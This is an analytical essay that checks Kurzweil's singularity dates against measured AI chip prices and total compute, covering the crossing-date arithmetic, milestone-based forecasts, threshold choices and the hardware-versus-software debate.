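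Price-performance measures how much computing power a buyer could get for the money, but for a generation AI researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Their machines stayed at about 1 MIPS from the 1950s until around 1990, while the cost fell from about a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands in the mid-1980s. Speeds then rose to 100 MIPS by the mid-1990s, and robots began to do things like driving long distances fast.

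### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 bought. His points curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, because the doubling time had shortened from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001.

He explained this by what he called the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of a technology to make the next one, so progress accelerates. As the technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which speeds progress further. He thought the same law applied to biological evolution and to technology in general.

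Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, the last of the five technologies on Kurzweil's chart. The earlier four were electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors. In his account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, and another takes over as the curve flattens. He expected chipmakers to run out of room to shrink transistors by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend after that. His evidence was that one technology had already replaced another four times. That makes it reasonable to expect a fifth replacement, but it doesn't show that the new technology will arrive on time or improve at the old rate.

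*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts the law into equations. Let V be computing speed per unit of cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Speed depends on knowledge, and computers help people to gain more of it:

**V = c1W and dW/dt = c2V**

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W, whose solution is W = W0e^(c1c2t). Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time, and V grows at the same rate.

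To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil added N, the resources that people devote to computing, which also grow exponentially:

**N = c3e^(c4t) and dW/dt = c2NV**

The growth rate of knowledge is now c1c2N, so it rises in step with spending. With W0 as a constant, the solution has one exponential inside another:

**W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4)e^(c4t)]**

Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. Whenever spending doubles, the doubling time of price-performance halves.

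He also showed how much the result depends on the exact form of the feedback. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W raised to any power above one, it becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil rejected that version because matter and energy are apparently finite and because the past data fitted a double exponential. He also derived a double exponential without any growth in spending, by assuming a network effect in which dW/dt = W + W ln W. The data can't be used to tell which of these mechanisms is at work, because the chart records only V and nobody measures W.

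### The dates on Kurzweil's curve

The dates themselves come from a curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

**calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)**

For 2023, 3.4 to the power of 1.23 is about 4.5. Six times that is 27, and subtracting 11 leaves 16, so $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second, his figure for one brain. The formula also gives the doubling time at any date:

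| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^-5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 10^26 | 8 months |

On the same curve, one brain's capacity costs one cent in 2037. The shrinking doubling time brings the 2049 date forward by only about four years. Going from one brain to ten billion takes about 33 doublings, which would take until about 2053 if the doubling time stayed at 11 months after 2023.

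The curve fits badly with the equations meant to explain it. In the formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold every century. The equations make that rate proportional to spending on computing (N), so spending would also have to rise 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Actual spending grew far faster, from a small trade in office machines to around a trillion dollars a year in 2005, by Kurzweil's own estimate. If spending speeds up progress, each extra dollar has added far less than the equations assume.

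Kurzweil gave different years for the $1,000 brain. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave 2019. The 2001 essay lists 2023 among its main dates, but a later passage predicts that personal computers will reach that capacity "by around 2020". *A singularity q + a* (2005) also gave 2020. The essay used 2 × 10^16 for the brain and the 2005 appendix used 10^16, yet both gave 2023, because a factor of two shifts the date by less than a year on the curve.

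For the years from 2000 onwards, Kurzweil based his 2001 projection on the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he thought specialised hardware could do at least a hundred times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. This assumption brought his dates forward by about six years. A fair check of the projection would therefore use chips designed for neural networks, which now exist in large numbers.

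### The arithmetic behind 2045

None of the dates on the curve is 2045. Kurzweil derived that one in the third chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the steps. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second. By then the world will spend at least $10^12 a year on computing, enough for 10^9 purchases of $1,000 each:

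**10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second of new capacity a year**

This equals Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains, so he put aggregate parity, measured by annual production, in the early 2030s. He wrote that parity would not yet be the singularity, because it would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

By the middle of the 2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, and the same spending produces a billion times as much as all human brains:

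**10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second of new capacity a year**

Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, more than a decade after machine computation would equal human computation. He used his own judgement to choose the multiple of human computation that machines would have to reach.

The chapter and the appendix give different dates for the same capacities. On the appendix's curve, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second by about 2026, several years earlier than in the chapter, but doesn't buy 10^26 until 2049, several years later than in the chapter. In 2045 the curve gives about 2.4 × 10^24 per $1,000. A trillion dollars would then buy about 25 million times the capacity of the human race, a fortieth of the billion times that Kurzweil wanted.

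The chapter's figures are also hard to reconcile. Going from 10^17 in about 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months. AI Impacts quotes a range of 10^26 to 10^29 for new capacity per year in the early 2030s, and the calculation looks more reasonable from the top of that range. At 10^29, $1,000 already buys 10^20, so capacity would only need to double every eight months, which is about the rate on the curve for the 2040s. But annual production would then already equal a thousand times the capacity of the human race in the early 2030s, and the crossing would come even earlier.

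The two parts of the book differ on how much the world was spending. The chapter puts it at more than $10^11 a year, rising to $10^12 by 2030, whereas the appendix puts it at about $10^12 already. That tenfold difference shifts the forecast date by about three years if capacity doubles annually. These discrepancies are much smaller than the errors that appeared when the forecasts were compared with real machines.

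### Supercomputers

Kurzweil's supercomputer dates were a little early. In 2001 he cited IBM's plan for Blue Gene, a machine intended to reach 10^15 calculations per second by 2005, and he expected supercomputers to match a brain by 2010. In 2005 he put the fastest machines at 10^14, a tenth of the speed planned for Blue Gene, but still expected 10^16 by the end of the decade. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in November 2011, on the standard benchmark for ranking supercomputers. China's Tianhe-2 passed the higher figure of 2 × 10^16 in 2013.

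An error of one to three years is small for forecasts made six to twelve years ahead. Capacity also doubled about once a year, as he had said, rising from 10^14 in 2005 to 10^16 in 2011. But these figures are for the largest machines, and governments could keep them rising by paying for bigger ones, such as the K computer, which cost about a billion dollars.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing, found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By June 2025 it had reached about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which equals 30,000 brains at Kurzweil's figure for one brain.

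### What $1,000 buys

The $1,000 forecast fared far worse. Epoch AI calculated how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It measured performance in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, so dividing by 16 gives the speed at 16-bit precision. At that precision, $1,000 bought about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s in early 2023. Kurzweil's curve gives 10^16 for that year, nearly 300 times as much.

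By the end of 2025 the figure had risen to about 9 × 10^13, but the curve had risen to about 10^17, more than a thousand times too high. Inflation explains little of this gap, since prices have less than doubled since 2001. Nvidia's profit margin also explains little of it. The cheapest computing in the data came from Google's TPU v6e chip, which Google obtained at close to the cost of production. At that price $1,000 bought about 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is still about 40 times less than 10^16.

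The comparison also favors the machines because Epoch used the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach, and counted only the price of the chip or card, not the server around it.

Moravec's last forecast has held up much better. He predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations per second by about 2030, and AI chips were within about 10 per cent of that by the end of 2025. Much of the difference between his record and Kurzweil's comes from their estimates of the brain's computing capacity, as Moravec's is a hundredth of Kurzweil's. Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 lies between them, and $1,000 bought about a tenth of that at the end of 2025.

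However, Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would also take 100 million megabytes of memory. An H100 has about 80,000 megabytes and cost around $26,000 in 2025, so $1,000 buys roughly 3,000 megabytes of fast memory. At that rate, the machine he described is still tens of thousands of times too expensive.

Kurzweil's error came from his doubling time. Epoch found that performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3. Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

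Three years is a short period for estimating a trend, but longer comparisons give similar or slower rates. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, also a doubling every 1.7 years. An earlier study by Epoch AI put the doubling time at about 2.5 years for graphics processors in general and 2.1 years for those used in machine learning.

Feeding the 1.7-year doubling time into the crossing-date formula gives new dates for the old thresholds:

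| Speed per $1,000 | Original forecast | At the 2023–2025 rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec, about 2030 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2019 to 2023 | 2037 | 2035 to 2041 |
| 10^17 | Kurzweil, early 2030s | 2043 | 2040 to 2049 |
| 10^26 | Kurzweil, 2045 or 2049 | 2094 | 2082 to 2118 |

The bottom row shows how much the 2045 date depends on a doubling time of less than a year. It is not a serious prediction, because three years of prices are too few to extrapolate across seven decades. At the measured rate, a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move the date by only 17 years. Using Kurzweil's doubling time instead of the measured one moves it by almost half a century.

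### What Kurzweil kept and changed in 2024

Kurzweil kept both of his main dates in *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel. He still expected AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges cannot tell it from a person in a text conversation, by 2029, and the singularity to come in 2045. He wrote of the trend in computing that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

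His own numbers do not support this. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every sixteen months, which is the doubling time he gives elsewhere in the later book. In 2005 he had written that price-performance was doubling "about every year" and would grow a millionfold in twenty years. Eighteen annual doublings would have multiplied the computing a dollar buys by about 260,000, more than twenty times the growth he reported.

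A doubling time of sixteen months is shorter than Epoch's 1.7 years, and part of the difference may come from counting simpler operations. The 2004 cluster at Virginia Tech delivered about 1.7 × 10^9 calculations per second per $1,000 on a benchmark that uses 64-bit numbers. Growth from there to 9 × 10^13 at the end of 2025 means a doubling every 17 months, but the later figure is for 16-bit numbers, which are much easier to process. Epoch's measure adjusts for number length, so switching to shorter numbers does not count as progress.

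Kurzweil also changed how he described the trend. In 2001 he stressed that his chart curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, which he took as evidence of a second level of exponential growth. He calls the chart in the 2024 introduction, which covers 1939 to 2023, "a roughly straight line". His figures still imply some acceleration, from a doubling every 20 months between 1959 and 2005 to one every 16 months since. But his fitted curve put the doubling time at 11 months by 2023.

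The meaning of 2045 has shifted too. In 2005 it was the year when the machine intelligence created in that year alone would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. In the new book it is when people will have extended their own minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. The old threshold amounts to a billion brains per living person, so the new one is lower by a factor of perhaps a hundred or more. This makes up for some of the lost growth. At one doubling every sixteen months from the end of 2025, $1,000 would not buy the 10^26 calculations per second needed for the old threshold until about 2079.

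One of the book's illustrations can mislead readers about prices. Kurzweil wrote that a Google Cloud A3 virtual machine could carry out 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second in 2023. The A3 runs on H100s, and reaching that speed takes about 26,000 of them, which would have cost close to $800 million that year. By his 2005 estimate of the brain's computing capacity, that speed equals 2,600 brains, at about $300,000 each.

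Kurzweil's better evidence for the 2029 date came from what AI systems could do. He listed successes at games, bar exams and writing code, and pointed out that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had also moved to 2029. Forecasters there had earlier favoured the 2040s or 2050s. AI advanced even though hardware was a few hundred times more expensive than he had predicted, which suggests that its progress did not depend on the $1,000 threshold.

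### The growth of total AI computing

Aggregate parity depends on how many machines exist as well as on what each one costs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates the number of AI chips sold by the largest designers and converts them to H100-equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. It counts chips when they are ready to install, which can be months before they run, and does not subtract retired chips. It leaves out phones, personal computers and game consoles, so it covers only the part of the world's computing that AI companies use.

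Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 20 million provide 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That equals two million human brains by Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 per brain, or 20 million by Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15. It is one five-thousandth of Kurzweil's 10^26 for the human race.

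Total capacity has grown very fast, but its growth is slowing. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That rate probably overstates the early growth, because the count included only Nvidia's chips for 2022, adding Google's from 2023 and other companies' from 2024. The total tripled in 2025. It grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its hardware research.

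Growth in the computing capacity sold each quarter has slowed more sharply. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that this capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth in 2023 was exceptional because companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, goes on sale.

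Most of this growth came from spending. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the AI chips in Epoch's price data in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold increase after inflation. Over the same period, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Kurzweil's law is mainly about performance per dollar, and his equations treat spending, N, as growing only gradually. His forecast for spending was still closer than his forecast for prices. He assumed $1 trillion a year by 2030, and Epoch estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres alone will approach that rate in 2026.

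If annual production of computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach Kurzweil's figure for all human brains, 10^26 FLOP/s, in about 2035, a few years after his date of the early 2030s. Total capacity tripled in 2025, which means that manufacturers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^26 FLOP/s requires another 13 doublings, which would take a little under ten years at nine months each.

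For that forecast to hold, though, spending on chips would have to grow by about 68 per cent a year, even if performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 per cent a year. The 2025 total of about $200 billion would become some $30 trillion by 2035, roughly a quarter of current world output. Epoch notes that investment in AI already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, and almost 1 per cent of gross world product. Computing at the leading AI companies has recently quadrupled each year, roughly, and Epoch thinks growth at that pace is feasible for long only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. An extrapolation to 2035 therefore comes close to assuming the economic transformation that the crossing date is supposed to predict.

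If spending on chips instead levels off at Kurzweil's $10^12 a year, annual production can grow only as prices fall. It reaches 10^26 FLOP/s when $1,000 buys 10^17 FLOP/s, which happens in about 2043 if prices keep falling at their 2023 to 2025 rate.

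## How objective the crossing date is

Anyone can check the arithmetic behind a crossing date. Machine capacity and human capacity are both measured in operations per second, so a reader who doubts the forecast can change one number and see how far the date moves. A prediction that machines will be wiser than people by some year doesn't allow this check, because there is no unit for measuring wisdom.

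The machine figure is easier to check than the human one. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing the company's revenue from AI computing by the average price of its chips, and publishes the code. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch's figures for some other companies are less reliable, and for Huawei it relies on outside analysts' estimates.

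Errors of this size hardly matter, because the formula takes a logarithm. If the world stock were 15 per cent larger than Epoch estimates, machines would be a fifth of a doubling further ahead, and at one doubling every nine months the crossing would come less than two months sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, against Epoch's 20 million for the end of 2025, a difference that also shifts the crossing by about two months. The two totals are probably not independent, since their growth rates and the shares of the main companies match.

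The estimate of human computation uses the same units as the machine estimate but is much less certain. Carlsmith's range for one brain runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of ten thousand. That is about 13 doublings, so at the same doubling time it makes the crossing date uncertain by only about ten years.

### Dates from milestones and from polls

Some writers have dated the singularity without counting computations. They list the major events of history, note that the gaps between them get shorter, and calculate when the gaps would shrink to zero.

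Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did this with a list by the forecaster Theodore Modis that Kurzweil had used in one of his charts. It begins with the origin of the Galaxy and ends with the decoding of DNA. For each event, Korotayev divided one by the number of years until the next, which gives a rate of major changes per year. He then searched for the end date that let a simple curve fit these rates best:

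**rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)**

The formula gives about one major change per millennium two thousand years before 2029, and about one per century two hundred years before. In 2029 it divides by zero, so unlike an exponential curve it has a true mathematical singularity. It fits Modis's list almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a list from different sources, which puts the singularity in 2027.

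The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one event falls x years before the end date and the next falls x/2 years before that date. The gap between them is x/2 years, so the rate is 2/x, which is almost exactly Korotayev's formula. Any list in which each event is about half as far from the end date as the one before produces this curve.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Schmidhuber arranged history this way, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 2^9 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture began 2^7 lifetimes before, and the industrial revolution began 2^2 lifetimes before. Personal computers and the World Wide Web came half a lifetime before.

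Schmidhuber then gave a reason to distrust the pattern. People and history books may cover longer stretches of time in the same space the further back they go, so that two lifetimes of distant history get as much attention as one lifetime of more recent history. Events would then seem to speed up towards any historian's own time. A historian in 1525 could have noted the printing press in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber also said that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the convergence, which might have influenced his choice of events.

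Panov and Modis worked separately, and their lists differ a good deal, so their agreement is the best evidence for the milestone method. But both looked back from the same decade. If the pattern comes from how people remember the past, their lists would still converge at about the same date.

The curve also doesn't settle what will happen at the end. Korotayev thought 2029 was more likely to mark an inflection point, after which change will slow down, and saw no reason to expect technology to accelerate by many orders of magnitude around then. World population offers a precedent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster fitted a similar curve to population figures, and by Korotayev's account it reaches infinity in about 2027, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s and the total is now about 8.3 billion. Taken literally, the milestone formula implies that by the end of 2026 changes on the scale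 of the industrial revolution arrive about once a year. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, report that contributors to their book on the subject could not agree whether the trend leads to a technological singularity, levels off, or exists at all.

A count of computing capacity is more objective than a list of milestones in one important respect. Compiling the list requires judging the importance of every entry, whereas a chip's speed does not depend on how anyone remembers it. The data on computing capacity are also easier to trace. Korotayev would have preferred to analyse another of Kurzweil's milestone charts, but could not find the source of its data.

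Schmidhuber noticed that his milestones converged around the time, between 2030 and 2040, when a single machine would approach the computing power of all human brains combined. He assumed that computers would become about a thousand times faster per decade, or double in speed every year. At the slower rate that Epoch measured for AI chips between 2023 and 2025, $1,000 would not buy that much computing until the 2090s, so the two methods no longer agree for a machine at that price.

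Experts answering a poll can take account of software, funding and politics, which a count of computations leaves out. But nobody can repeat the reasoning behind a poll. When the consensus on Metaculus moved to 2029, no formula showed how many years each piece of news had contributed. By contrast, most of the error in Kurzweil's failed forecast for $1,000 of computing could be traced to his doubling time.

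### The date on current figures

For aggregate parity, it helps to write the crossing-date formula with the human side split into parts:

**t\* = t0 + D × log2(k × b × P / M0)**

Here b is the capacity of one brain, P is the number of people, and k is the multiple of human computation that the forecaster uses as the threshold, with k = 1 for parity. At the end of 2025, M0 was about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, from 20 million H100-equivalents.

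With Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 8.3 billion people have a capacity of 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s. That is 415 times the machine figure, a gap of 8.7 doublings. At nine months per doubling, machines close the gap in 6.5 years and reach parity in mid-2032. Each tenfold change in any quantity used to calculate this ratio moves the date by about two and a half years.

The nine-month doubling time is Epoch AI's figure for the capacity sold each quarter. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Using the latest annual growth of the stock instead, 2.6-fold in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, brings the 2032 date forward by less than three months.

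Other periods give other rates. Epoch AI estimated 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022, which means a doubling every seven months. For Nvidia alone, it found growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019, or a doubling every ten months. The last column below shows a much slower case. It assumes that sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and that spending then stays level, so that later growth comes only from better chips. It also assumes that computing per dollar rises 30 per cent a year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate, and that nobody retires old chips.

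| Threshold | FLOP/s | Doubling every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 10 months | Level spending after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All brains, at 10^13 each | 8.3 × 10^22 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| All brains, at 10^15 each | 8.3 × 10^24 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2042 |
| Kurzweil's figure for all brains | 10^26 | 2033 | 2035 | 2036 | 2052 |
| All brains, at 10^17 each | 8.3 × 10^26 | 2034 | 2037 | 2038 | 2060 |
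| A billion times Kurzweil's figure | 10^35 | 2050 | 2057 | 2061 | 2131 |

The three measured growth rates give similar dates for parity, differing by only two years at 10^15 per brain, although they cover different periods and different sets of companies. Buyers' future spending affects the date much more than the choice among these rates, and it cannot be determined from past chip sales. If spending levels off after 2026, parity at 10^15 per brain comes ten years later than at the nine-month rate.

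The top row hardly changes from column to column because it requires so little growth. If each brain does only 10^13 FLOP/s, the chips sold by the end of 2025 already had about a quarter of humanity's capacity. If each brain does 10^17, they had about 1/40,000 of it. People who accept the same chip data can therefore disagree widely about how close parity is.

### What the forecaster has to choose

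The crossing date of mid-2032 depends on comparing all the AI chips sold, at their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, with all living people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each. The table below changes one part of this comparison at a time. It keeps the nine-month doubling time for every case except the $1,000 machine, which uses the 1.7-year doubling time for price-performance.

| Choice | Alternative | Effect on the mid-2032 date |
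|---|---|---|
| Stock or flow | Capacity produced in one year | 7 months later |
| Chips sold or running | 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation | 3 to 7 months later |
| Peak or actual speed | Chips average a third of their peak | 14 months later |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit numbers | 9 months earlier |
| Numerical precision | 64-bit numbers, at the H100's speed ratio | about 3 years later |
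| Which computers count | Other devices double the total | 9 months earlier |
| Whose brains count | Chips in the United States against its residents | about 3 years earlier |
| Estimate for one brain | 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 years earlier or later |
| One brain or all | $1,000 of hardware against one brain | late 2031 |
| One brain or all | One H100 against one brain | already passed in 2022 |
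| Threshold | A billion times human capacity | 22 years later |

Most of the technical choices move the date by about a year or less, and readers can adjust for them if the forecaster states them clearly.

AI Impacts criticized Kurzweil for using a flow of computation instead of a stock. He wanted to compare all machine computation with all human computation, but calculated only the capacity that manufacturers would add in a year. AI Impacts considered this a minor gap because total capacity and one year's additions are probably similar if hardware lasts only a few years.

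How much this matters depends on the growth rate. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires any chips, a year's production is 1 − 1/g of the year-end stock. With annual doubling, which is roughly what Kurzweil expected, production is half the stock and reaches any threshold one year later than the stock does. At 2.5-fold growth the delay is seven months. At 30 per cent a year, production is less than a quarter of the stock, and the delay is more than five years. Retiring old chips shortens the delay. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years, and if every chip lasted exactly three years, the delay at 30 per cent growth would be a little over three years.

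AI Impacts also mentioned a third quantity, the amount of computing that machines actually do in a year, which is arguably the closest match to the human figure. Estimates like Carlsmith's use neurons' average firing rate, which is far below their maximum, while the machine figure is a maximum from a specification sheet. Kurzweil argued that machines have an advantage because they can run at peak capacity all the time, but real programs seldom reach a chip's peak speed. AI Impacts added that some advantages, such as accuracy, do not show that machines are better overall.

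Precision is harder to settle, because a brain has no number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and about a fifteenth as many on 64-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Bostrom counted each signal at a synapse as 5 bits, which would support using the 8-bit figure. Someone who thinks a brain's work depends on finely graded voltages might choose a higher precision.

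Which chips to count is also a matter of definition. Epoch leaves out Nvidia's gaming processors, although some people use them for AI, and its chips for self-driving cars. It counts sales of the L40, a lesser data-centre chip, as zero because little information exists. These exclusions make sense for a study of the AI industry. The reason for leaving out games consoles is less obvious when the comparison covers every human brain, including the parts that control balance.

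Geography makes a larger difference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, and about 10 per cent to China. If these shares also applied at the end of 2025, American chips would match the brains of about 340 million Americans in 2029, and Chinese chips would match those of 1.4 billion Chinese people in 2033. A world total makes sense if the singularity is a single event for the whole species, but if a country with a large lead could bring it about alone, the worldwide date would be too late.

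FLOP/s may not be the right measure. Epoch AI's sales data count an H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, as 0.15 of an H100, but list its price as $12,000, compared with $25,000 for an H100. American export rules kept Chinese buyers from getting anything better, which explains part of the price. But the H20 also still has the fast memory that chips need to run a trained AI model, which peak FLOP/s doesn't measure.

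In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used Epoch's index of how well chips run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, to estimate the world's capacity to run them. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the count of 8-bit operations for the same chips grew 2.6-fold.

A growth rate of 4.6-fold a year means a doubling every five and a half months. At that rate, parity at 10^15 per brain would come at the end of 2029, and machines would reach a billion times Kurzweil's figure for humanity in 2045, the year he predicted. The match is a coincidence and doesn't support his forecast, because the index measures performance on a particular kind of AI work and nobody has measured a brain on the same scale. But the match shows how a forecaster who could pick the measure after seeing the results could arrive at almost any date.

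### The choice of threshold

Kurzweil sets the threshold at a billion times human computation rather than at parity, which delays the date by 22 years. Carlsmith's whole range of estimates for the brain's computation moves the date by less than half as much. AI Impacts could find no explanation for Kurzweil's threshold. The group found it unclear why the events of the mid-2040s would be profoundly disruptive but the parity he expected in the early 2030s would not.

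It suggested a more modest reading, in which a billion times human capacity is an upper bound, because something disruptive should surely have happened by the time machines are that powerful. This is plausible, but it changes the forecast from "in 2045" to "by 2045 at the latest", and it gives no reason to expect the change near the end of that period. A millionfold or trillionfold threshold would be just as easy to defend. At nine months per doubling, machines would reach the first seven and a half years before the billionfold threshold, and the second seven and a half years after it.

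Parity is a better choice in one way, because it requires no extra number. Two forecasters working independently would therefore probably both pick it, which makes it a useful convention for comparing forecasts. But a convention doesn't necessarily mark a real change. Air behaves differently around an aircraft that reaches the speed of sound, so engineers could discover that speed from test flights. No one has found a comparable change at the point where machines do as much computing as people. If machines with a hundredth of humanity's capacity were enough to transform society, the date at 10^15 per brain would be 2027 instead of 2032.

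Researchers might in principle find that economic growth or scientific discovery sped up sharply once machine capacity passed a certain level. That threshold would be a number of FLOP/s, which they could state without mentioning brains. They could not determine from it whether machines had reached parity with brains of 10^17 FLOP/s or a hundred times parity with brains of 10^15, because k and b enter the formula only as a product.

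The estimate of human capacity helps to date a singularity only if there is some reason for society to change when machine capacity reaches a particular multiple of it. Once forecasters have agreed on definitions, they can measure machine capacity to within a few months' growth, and better neuroscience could narrow the range for the brain. They would still have to choose the multiple by judging how society responds to machines.

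## Why enough hardware does not supply the software

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program, but the crossing-date formula has no term for software. This is the oldest objection to dating AI by its hardware. AI researchers were already arguing about it in the 1970s, when Moravec made his first estimate. The large AI models of the 2020s have settled much of the argument.

### Ideas or speed

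McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought hardware was hardly a constraint. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Those available to AI researchers ran at about 1 MIPS, a hundred-millionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. McCarthy added that most researchers thought human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive.

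McCarthy treated heavy computation as a sign that programmers did not understand the task. In chess, his example, people divide a position into parts, analyse each part, and then consider how the parts affect one another. Chess programs looked at the position as a whole and made up for it with extra computation, many millions of times as much for Deep Blue. If McCarthy was right, Moravec's check against chess fails, because Deep Blue needed its speed mostly to make up for a wasteful program, and that speed is a poor guide to what Kasparov's brain did.

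Moravec thought that AI improves as fast as researchers' hardware, and he found evidence for this in programs that read printed text as well as in robot vision. In the late 1980s, on computers of about 10 MIPS, the good programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by the late 1990s the best ones learned everything that way. Speech recognition had also shifted to learning from examples. Sphinx II, which Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, learned to detect words from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers.

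These examples suggest that a fast enough machine can learn what nobody knows how to program, so hardware could help to supply software. Moravec expected big computers at the factory to do the learning, under human supervision, and manufacturers to copy the results into many cheaper robots. But his examples can't show what faster hardware would have achieved by itself, because researchers were also inventing better learning methods during those years.

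### Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain's methods

AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil as calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he described the software of intelligence as even more critical. He expected to get that software by reverse-engineering the brain. Neuroscientists would scan it in fine detail and build a working model of each region, and AI researchers would then borrow the methods they found.

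In 2005 Kurzweil said researchers already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions, and IBM was starting to simulate about 10,000 neurons of the cortex. He called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. On that schedule, both the hardware and software for human-level AI would exist by the end of the 2020s.

He based these dates on another extrapolation. The resolution of brain scans and the amount of data from them were doubling every year, and he thought that good models soon followed good data. AI Impacts objected that he never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with that of hardware, so readers could not tell whether the software would arrive in time. Kurzweil had a doubling time, but no figure for how much of the brain scientists understood or how much they would have to understand. Scientists had failed to simulate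 even the worm *C. elegans*, which already suggested that the software might be late.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this part of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that brain science would have to speed up enormously to meet Kurzweil's schedule, and that science does not work that way. Important breakthroughs come irregularly, and some force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. Each advance makes the next one harder, which is the opposite of Kurzweil's accelerating returns.

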